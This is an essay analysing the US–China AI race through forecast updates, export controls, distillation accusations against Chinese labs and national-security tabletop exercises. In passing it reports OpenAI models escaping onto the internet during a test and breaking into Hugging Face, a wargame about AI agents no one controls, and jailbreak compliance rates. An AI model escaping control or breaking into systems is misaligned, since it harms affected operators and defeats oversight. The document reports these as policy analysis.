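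Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the things they could measure. They later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, although they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly and adopted a new method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies, then how quickly that gain is doubling. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the next doubling would raise it to 1, making them twice as fast as they would be without AI. They extend the trend until the gain is large enough for an automated coder.

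New evidence in November led to a much bigger change. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that a combined score for Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year until October 2025, and by about 29 points a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. On that guess, AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, since 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7.

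Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up came five months earlier than in the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

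The scenario can be five months late on this measure and still have been too optimistic about test scores, because the 75% figure describes how fast AI has improved since early 2025, while METR's estimate describes how much AI is now helping. METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from a 1.1 to a 2.9 times speed-up depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, and the low end would leave little to explain. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. The 80% figure is explicitly a guess. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors but doubted these would change the main conclusions.

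METR studied only one American company, so its findings do not show whether the American lead is growing. Chinese laboratories may get a similar boost later. *Why America Wins* argues that an earlier AGI would still favour the United States because China would have less time to build its own chip industry.

### What could put China ahead

AI 2027 acknowledges that slower AI progress would change its conclusion. China depends on foreign chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If export controls remain leaky, AI 2027 estimates that China could produce large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s and expects the American lead to shrink from slight in 2027 to almost nothing by 2030. Strict enforcement could delay China's independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s and preserve a strong American lead to 2035 and beyond. AI 2027 also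 expects China's surplus of electricity to matter more by then.

Sales of American chips could help China sooner. The essay assumed that smugglers would keep getting some chips through, but not that Washington would approve large sales. In 2026 the Trump administration became willing to license sales of Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Sales of three million, the number considered by the Council on Foreign Relations, would match all the computing power China has in the scenario in mid-2026. If the essay's shares are treated as units, China's 15 would become 30. A project that pooled two-thirds of them would have 20, compared with 15 to 20 for the leading American project, so the American advantage would disappear.

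Officials disagree about the danger. According to Fudan University, Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed in May that Trump had allowed some chip sales, but said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology that it could reverse engineer and use to leapfrog the United States. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told a congressional committee in June that smuggling and loopholes might already have let vast quantities of advanced American AI technology reach China. The restrictions the United States placed on rented chips in November reduce China's access to such technology.

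A crisis over Taiwan is the most obvious omission from the essay, as one reader commented beneath it. In the scenario, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips and Chinese hawks call for a blockade or an invasion, but TSMC's factories never stop running.

If they did, the United States would keep the chips it already had. The scenario's figures imply a world total of about 25 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, so an American leader with 20% would have 5 million. China could pool about 2 million and add 800,000 a year from Huawei. Even if all of Huawei's chips went to one project, China would need almost four years to catch up, and longer if Huawei lost the Taiwanese wafers and Korean memory it still uses. A blockade would therefore help China most if AGI was several years away. It could help sooner if fighting also destroyed American data centres or their power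 supplies.

The essay ends by asking for much stronger enforcement of export controls. It says a few hundred million dollars could decide who dominates the future, and notes that the bureau responsible for the controls had a budget of only $200 million. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this winner-takes-all thinking has taken over Washington and makes a conflict with China more likely, including over Taiwan. The essay's authors say they would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a verified agreement between the United States and China bans runaway intelligence explosions and delays superintelligence until 2040, as Rodriguez and Cox describe.

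### How Chinese media retold it

Chinese coverage began within a day of publication, but much of it left out China. The technology outlet 新智元 ("New Intelligence Era") summarised the story in an article that also appeared on Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream news sites. Its timeline included the automation of programming and the rise of Agent-5 but omitted DeepCent, the theft and everything else about China. It also quoted critics such as Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, and reported that some experts found the forecast neither scientific nor realistic. On the video site Bilibili, someone posted a subtitled interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander that stopped before the section on the race with China.

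People wrote more freely on smaller sites. The blogger Liu Wei described the theft and the Chinese AI's betrayal, lightly disguising China as "East Big". He argued that AI 2027 overlooked shortages of energy and data. Another writer presented the scenario as science fiction and covered the race, the theft and Taiwan, but his post had 24 views two weeks later.

The liveliest debate was on Zhihu, where a question about the forecast drew more than 155,000 views in a few days. Hu Yiming linked it to an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI, criticised its treatment of China and warned against keeping AGI research secret. Zhang Shengwu thought political instability and human behaviour could upset the timeline. Others called the forecast "semi-science fiction" and suspected it was meant to influence American policy, though one user took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions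 had held up well. Many objected to China being the villain. *Why America Wins* disclaims any intent to belittle Chinese achievements, but this does not answer the complaint about how the story portrays China's intentions.

Chinese censors did not block the *AI 2027* website in the weeks after publication, even though the Communist Party loses power in one of its endings. The passages missing from Chinese articles may therefore reflect caution by writers and editors more than official orders. The lack of a block is also evidence that Beijing did not yet treat a race to AGI as a sensitive security matter. That evidence is weak, because censors worry most about material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and few Chinese readers saw the full story. If censors began consistently blocking foreign forecasts about AGI while official media promoted a single account of China's progress,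 that would suggest the government's view had changed.

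## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In *AI 2027*, China stays close to the United States by pooling its chips. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, thinks the size of the American lead depends mostly on decisions in Washington. Its *2028*, a policy paper from 14 May 2026, sets out two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its export controls, stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and leads by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

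These policies would help Anthropic's business. It sells access to Claude, and Chinese companies sell cheaper alternatives. Anthropic wants the government to keep American chips from those companies, stop them from training on Claude's outputs, and promote American AI abroad. This commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but some of the main evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check.

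### Two versions of 2028

Both scenarios assume that transformative AI, which Anthropic calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", will have arrived by 2028. If the United States has tightened its controls, every leading laboratory is American, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. Chinese companies find customers only in a few autocracies. The American lead also reinforces itself by attracting allies and scientists and giving Washington more leverage over Beijing.

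If the United States has not acted, Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones, but China's businesses and armed forces adopt AI faster. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and offer cheap models that are good enough for most customers. China can spare its own chips for export because it meets demand at home with American chips that it buys under licence, smuggles or rents. Huawei makes only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, so these data centres would have to be small, though running a modest model takes far fewer chips than training one.

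Neither scenario has China clearly ahead. Anthropic's introduction warns of Chinese companies "even overtaking America", but the scenarios go no further than near parity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). But distilling a model does not rule out passing it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, gives a counterexample in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to distillation from newer versions of Opus. He thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese models will pass American ones this way.

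Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries make the best use of AI in their businesses and public services.
- **Global distribution:** which countries supply the chips and models that the world economy runs on.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

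Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important factor in the race, because better models bring military power and customers. But it accepts that China could lead overall with slightly weaker models if it used them more widely. It defers discussion of resilience, although the rapid adoption it recommends could put people out of work and make a country less stable.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that China would win on adoption. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, he points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He also disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Even at OpenAI, a team of three engineers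 who had AI write all their code spent every Friday for a time cleaning up the output.

Ding's history is good evidence about hospitals and armies, which have to retrain people and reorganise their work, but weaker evidence about hacking, because an intelligence agency could use a new model on the day it was finished. In April Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and that month Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Ding thinks this argument has some validity, but he isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

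Ding also rejects the idea that countries must choose between an American and a Chinese set of technologies. The American search company Perplexity lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and has offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship. A country might similarly run a Chinese model on American chips, and it would then be hard to say whether the US or China had won on global distribution.

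### From chips to a growing lead

Anthropic's case for a long lead starts with chips. More computing power lets a company train better models and serve more customers. It also lets researchers run more experiments and so find more algorithms that use chips more efficiently, which widens the lead. Anthropic expects this effect to strengthen as models do more of the research. Anthropic acknowledges that scarcity has made Chinese laboratories inventive, but says their inventions have not made up for the shortage.

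Past discoveries give this some support. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of computing power, developed modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. But rich companies can also hire the best people. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Money may therefore explain some of the discoveries that Anthropic attributes to chips. Competitors may also soon reproduce a discovery, as DeepSeek did with R1.

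Anthropic does not show how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the assumptions in AI 2027 give a similar figure. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows fourfold a year:

lag = 12 × log(11) ÷ log(4) ≈ 21 months

However, the United States already has a seven- to ninefold advantage, for which the same formula gives a lag of 17 to 19 months. The best public Chinese models are actually three to nine months behind, so something is shortening the lag by roughly a year.

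Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese laboratories get American chips through loopholes and copy American models through distillation. If so, stopping both could produce something like the lead it describes. But export controls would not stop Chinese laboratories from learning from published research and making their own discoveries, and America's chips would still be split among several rival companies.

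### Smuggled and rented chips

There is strong evidence that American chips reach Chinese laboratories despite the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their best models on restricted chips rented in Southeast Asia. The House voted 369 to 22 in January to extend export controls to such rentals, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The Commerce Department itself restricted some rentals in November.

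These cases show that the controls can be evaded, but not how many months of progress China gains as a result. But Chinese executives have said that a shortage of computing power is one of the main things holding their models back. They would have less reason to complain if smuggling and renting had made up for the controls.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February, when its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the companies behind the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Arbel and Tokson cite. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000.

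The numbers rose steeply over the summer. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
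| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

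On 8 September, a day before China's public response, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory. They said Chinese companies had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the "critical core" of those companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

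Independent researchers mostly accept that distillation is happening but doubt that it matters this much. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that the evidence for it was strong, but that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies keep up (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Distillation can speed up or replace parts of training, but it cannot reproduce a whole model. Toner thinks other factors, including the skill of Chinese scientists and the theft of secrets by hackers and insiders, matter at least as much. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, calls distillation a shortcut to useful training data, "nothing more, nothing less". One laboratory told him it had tried Chinese data suppliers and found their work poor.

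Lambert interpreted the February figures by assuming that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 to 400 billion. That was enough to make a real difference, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens in the stage of training that teaches a model by example. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times the Moonshot and MiniMax total.

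But quantity is a crude measure, because answers from a stronger model sometimes make a weaker one worse. Lambert's main doubt is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. Another model's answers can give it a good start, particularly in an unfamiliar subject, but they cannot replace its own attempts, which take most of the computing power. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concluded that distillation was becoming less important as companies relied more on reinforcement learning.

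DeepSeek's record supports him. The company accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, yet its V4 Pro, released in April, was the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic could count only what it detected, and DeepSeek may have copied other American models. Still, if distillation were the core of Chinese progress, the companies that did the most of it should have the best models, but there is little sign of that.

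### What the accused companies say

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February accusation when TechInformed reported it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer questions about the September advisory.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in July that because Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had come out on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Lambert agrees that Fable probably played no part. Anthropic's September report names only Zhipu as trying to distil Fable, but it also describes campaigns against Anthropic's Opus models. Xian's reply is therefore a good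 answer to the claim about Fable, but it does not address the millions of exchanges with Opus.

In a statement in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation was common in both countries, two claims that are hard to reconcile. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run Global Times that the ministry repeated the second claim in September and accused Washington of a double standard.

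American companies distil their own models, but Anthropic objects to the fake accounts and to the use of Claude to build a competitor. Shen cites posts on X in which several experts said this was not theft of intellectual property, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Toner calls it a breach of contract and thinks it might sometimes also count as taking trade secrets. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that the practice is illegal, which suggests the current law is uncertain. Ding questions whether Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books.

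Stopping distillation may be harder than restricting chips. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market that sells access to Claude in China for as little as a tenth of the official price. Its customers include students, programmers and hobbyists. The operators also sell records of customers' conversations to companies that want training data. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on distilling Fable's hacking abilities because the safeguards were too strong, but then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. One company's defences may achieve little unless its competitors match them.

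Toner also warns that aggressive measures could block legitimate customers and make American companies less competitive. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert worries that talk of "distillation attacks" will lead people to associate an ordinary research method with crime. Just Security argues for government action on national security grounds, because copied abilities could reach the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services. That concern would apply even if distillation were not the main source of Chinese progress.

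### Whether controls speed up China's own chips

Anthropic answers the usual objection to export controls, that they encourage China to build its own chip industry, by arguing that Beijing was already trying to do so. China launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip investment fund years before the controls, and still cannot make enough advanced chips. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

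China had wanted its own chips for years, but Chan found that its drive to make them sped up after the American restrictions. Chinese companies now have a much larger share of their home market. Part of that rise doesn't reflect higher production, because excluding Nvidia would increase their share even if they made no more chips. Still, the exclusion gives them customers and money that they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia.

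Controls reduce China's chip supply immediately, while a new chip industry takes years to build. Huawei's output is forecast to fall further behind Nvidia's. Even if the controls spurred Huawei to double its output relative to Nvidia's every year, starting from 4%, it would not catch up until 2031. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, faster Chinese chipmaking would come too late to matter much.

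Ding doubts that date. He thinks AI may take a decade or more to affect national power, which would give China time to build an independent industry and supply chains that future controls could not reach. He also notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and compares AGI to a basketball prospect who was always "two years away from being two years away". That comparison looks weaker now, because by November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which too wants stricter export controls, expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But even if Ding is wrong about when AGI arrives, armies and businesses could still take years to use it well, as he expects.

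### Whether a large lead helps safety talks

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and says the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. One reason is that if a rival is close behind, American companies may release models too early and governments may hesitate to regulate. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a long lead would leave time for safety work. The other reason is that a country with much better AI has more leverage over Beijing, because it has more to offer or withhold.

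Anthropic has evidence that Chinese safety practices are weaker. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards), the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are a reason to want an agreement, but they do not show that a larger American lead would make China more willing to sign one.

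Ding thinks tighter chip controls would make China less willing to cooperate. He is especially concerned about agreements that use features of the chips to check what each country is doing, because China would have to trust technology that the United States had been using against it. He accepts that the controls might be justified despite this drawback, but wants their supporters to acknowledge it. He also cites a game theory model in which more competitors sometimes reduce the danger.

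China's behaviour in September 2026 fits neither view neatly. The day after the American advisory on distillation, the Commerce Ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. The Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded but urged more cooperation, and officials still expected Trump and Xi to discuss AI later that month. American pressure had not stopped Beijing from talking. But the US led by only a few months, so China's response did not show what it would do if it were two years behind.

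A large lead could also make Washington less willing to agree. In one ending of AI 2027, the Americans refuse China's offer of a pause because they are winning. Anthropic assumes the United States would use its advantage to negotiate, but a government that expected its lead to keep growing might prefer to wait. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, when the lead was still much shorter than the 12 to 24 months in his company's paper.

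China's response would probably depend on what the United States proposed. A joint freeze on development would keep China two years behind for as long as it lasted, and China would have to trust the United States not to exploit the gap. Sharing warnings about models that evade control would require a much smaller sacrifice from China and would help both countries, whichever was ahead.

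## Crisis exercises in which officials play out the race

Anthropic expects a large lead to help the United States negotiate, and Aschenbrenner wanted one so the country could slow down for safety. Both plans depend on what American leaders would do under pressure. Tabletop exercises are one way to find out, and RAND's "Day After AGI" is the main series on AGI.

### Two hours as the president's advisers

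An exercise lasts two hours, and players do not have to prepare. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They work out what it means for the country, discuss their options and recommend a course of action to the president. In a second turn, they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and decide again.

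RAND's analysts then search the notes from each session for the judgements that decisions depended on, and for tools and plans that players wished the government already had. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *Infinite Potential*, a title shared by every report in the series. They doubt that the government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because AGI's effects are so uncertain. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want officials to practise responding to them.

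By October 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. They took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out at about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds by 2026. Many have little to do with China. *Infinite Potential*, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Sytsma (2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where senior officials played cabinet members (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026).

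The American players are policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, so only some are officials. Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 players in four runs of one scenario were current or former US officials, including seven who had held top posts. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. One run had only current or former officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts. RAND reports the four runs together, so readers cannot tell whether the officials decided differently from the analysts.

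### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the race that people in Washington talk about. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company tells the government that it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

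The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. For China, $200 billion would be about 11 times Alibaba's planned annual spending, but money alone would not get the country enough advanced chips in 12 months. The American company's claim was also suspect because the company was asking for help. Players wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims like these for itself, at home and abroad. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies before the technology became more powerful.

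They then argued about what was holding the American companies back. Players often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. A power station approved in response would probably not open until after the 12 months, but a company could begin training on government data much sooner.

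Players disagreed more deeply over what to do about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Everyone had heard the same briefing, so the disagreement came mostly from what they already believed about AI.

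Players who believed in a first-mover advantage, whose existence is disputed, took more seriously the options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

Both briefings relied on the term AGI, but players defined it differently, and how much time they thought they had depended on their definition. Someone who pictures a system that can quickly design its own successor may think the government has weeks to respond. Someone who pictures a very capable office worker may think it has years, because companies and armed forces would still have to put the system to use. RAND could test how much these definitions mattered by telling some groups exactly what the Chinese and American systems could do, without calling them AGI.

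RAND chose players for their experience and knowledge, not as a representative sample, so the six runs are better evidence of why officials might disagree than of how many would take each side. By the end of 2026, when a scenario written in 2025 would be taking place, there was no public sign of a Chinese programme like the one in the first turn. The September dispute over whether OpenAI had reached AGI was closer to the second turn.

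### When players suspect China

Players favoured aggressive responses in Cyber Surprise, another RAND scenario, in which a Chinese AI system gives Beijing a sudden advantage in cyber operations. This is probably because such an advantage leaves less room for debate than a programme that might produce AGI in a year. Beijing could use it immediately, and Washington would not know which systems were safe. In a similar RAND exercise about a cyberattack, Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

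RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* recommends preparing for technological surprise and looking for ways AI could give the United States a "wonder weapon". If the United States found one, Beijing would be in the position of the players in Cyber Surprise. In 2026, China's minister of state security warned about American models and called for stronger AI security. His response was much more restrained than what RAND's American players had recommended, though the threat was also less immediate.

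In the other cyberattack scenario, Robot Insurgency, someone takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world. The players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI system had escaped control, they wanted to work with China immediately to stop it from spreading.

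The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while working closely with it. In the second turn, a week later, players learn that the attackers were AI agents that no one controlled. By then, a government that had blamed China in the first week might have started a confrontation with the country whose help it most needed.

Players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four runs, they also wanted the US and Chinese governments to set up a back channel before a crisis for discussing rogue AI.

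The premise has become less far-fetched since RAND ran these exercises in 2025. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had found a way onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI could explain what its models had been trying to do, but a government that discovered a similar intrusion by a foreign company's model might have to decide how to respond before it had an explanation.

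### Intelligence Rising

RAND writes the second turn of its exercise in advance, so players never see how China would respond to their decisions. In Intelligence Rising, the game that TIME watched in Paris, other people play China and the AI companies. A game usually takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

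Two of the four teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent, and divides its research effort among possible technologies. It can keep either decision secret. Teams move without knowing what the others have chosen, and a facilitator then works out the results, sometimes with dice. Governments and companies have budgets and military, cyber and "soft" power (influence).

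They are all working towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In the game, AGI is one form of it. More than one team often reaches it in the final turn, so the race may have no clear winner. Each team then rolls dice to see whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any of them is unsafe. If every system has, say, an 80% chance of being safe:

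chance that all are safe = 0.8^(number of systems)

The chance falls from 80% with one system to 64% with two and 51% with three. A close finish is therefore more dangerous in the game even if no team takes more risk than it would alone.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found 12 recurring patterns. Some reflect how players behaved, but the rules may have encouraged several of them:

| What players often did | Rule that may have contributed |
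|---|---|
| Governments and companies stole models and research methods | Teams can build up cyber power and act in secret |
| The side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system | Teams have their own conditions for victory |
| Governments regulated too late | Companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| At least one party broke an agreement to slow down or work together | The facilitator asks each party in private whether it will comply |
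| A new American president abandoned the previous strategy | The United States holds an election every two turns |

Taiwan came up often but rarely decided the outcome. In about a third of the most recent games, China's need for chips led it to invade Taiwan and seize TSMC's factories. This set American companies back but did not stop AI progress. Chinese companies usually worked with their government from the beginning, while American companies were more likely to deceive theirs.

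No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. If teams like these delayed in 7% of games, the chance of seeing no delays in 40 independent games would be only about 5%. This is strong evidence about how teams play the game but weaker evidence about how companies would act, because a team that holds back in the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit, whereas a company that waited a month would still be in business.

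Players were sometimes willing to pause before reaching AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that outcomes were often better when teams did so and used the time to check that their systems were safe. Last-minute negotiations usually failed. Good outcomes were most likely when governments built trust over several years and then signed treaties with rigorous inspections. It also helped if each government was confident that its political system would survive a rival's victory, because otherwise it had a reason to attack before the rival deployed its AI.

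This experience made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI and more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. But none of the games took place in China, so they are not much evidence that the real China would be careful. Twenty-one were held in Britain, seven in the United States, and the rest elsewhere in Europe, in Singapore or, in eight cases, fully remotely.

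Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they had similar backgrounds. They completed a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory. Players tended to be young, well educated and affluent. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to do so, which made the discussions better informed but the players less typical of governments. The game also had no teams for the start-ups that were building some of the best models.

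The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would take rapid progress seriously. By 2024 they had found that the game's pace was closer to reality than their own expectations. The game was useful preparation in that respect, though one of its purposes was to raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

### Who plays China

Few Chinese officials take part in these exercises, and some designers have begun to use AI in their place. On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two House committees played the US government in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. An AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

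The sides divided tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and the AI systems that manage logistics. To win a target, a side needed at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans spread their defences widely, while Red Kraken concentrated its attacks. It first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, then attacked the companies and software that military transport relies on. By the third move it was attacking AI logistics software that the Americans had left undefended.

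The rules favoured an attacker that could respond to the defence. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on every target. An attacker who knows this can put six on each of five targets and win all five. Red Kraken's success is therefore good evidence that defenders need to plan for an opponent who adapts, but a competent human attacker could have shown this too.

CSIS considers the agent effective at mimicking Beijing and wants the government to use similar agents more widely. Past operations are a reasonable guide to how Chinese hackers might attack a port, but much weaker evidence of whether Xi would order the attack or accept a pause in AI development, the kind of decision that matters most in a race to AGI.

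Other researchers have examined whether AI can play a government convincingly. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 test in which NATO defence attachés faced an off-the-shelf AI system in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The organisers wanted to know whether the system would follow a consistent national strategy. A convincing opponent must be consistent, but a consistent system could still be wrong about what a particular government wants.

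An AI player also has tendencies of its own. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used AI players in a war game between two nuclear-armed countries and argue that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. If an AI playing China attacked, the attack might reflect the model rather than how China would act. Chinese scholars and former officials would be better-informed players, although they might be guarded in front of Americans.

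American players can be guarded too. Defense One (2026) reported that the organisers of the CSIS exercise asked reporters to leave before it began in earnest, so that lawmakers and their staff could take part more candidly. Privacy probably made the discussion more honest, but the public then had to rely on the organisers' account of it.

### What the designers decide in advance

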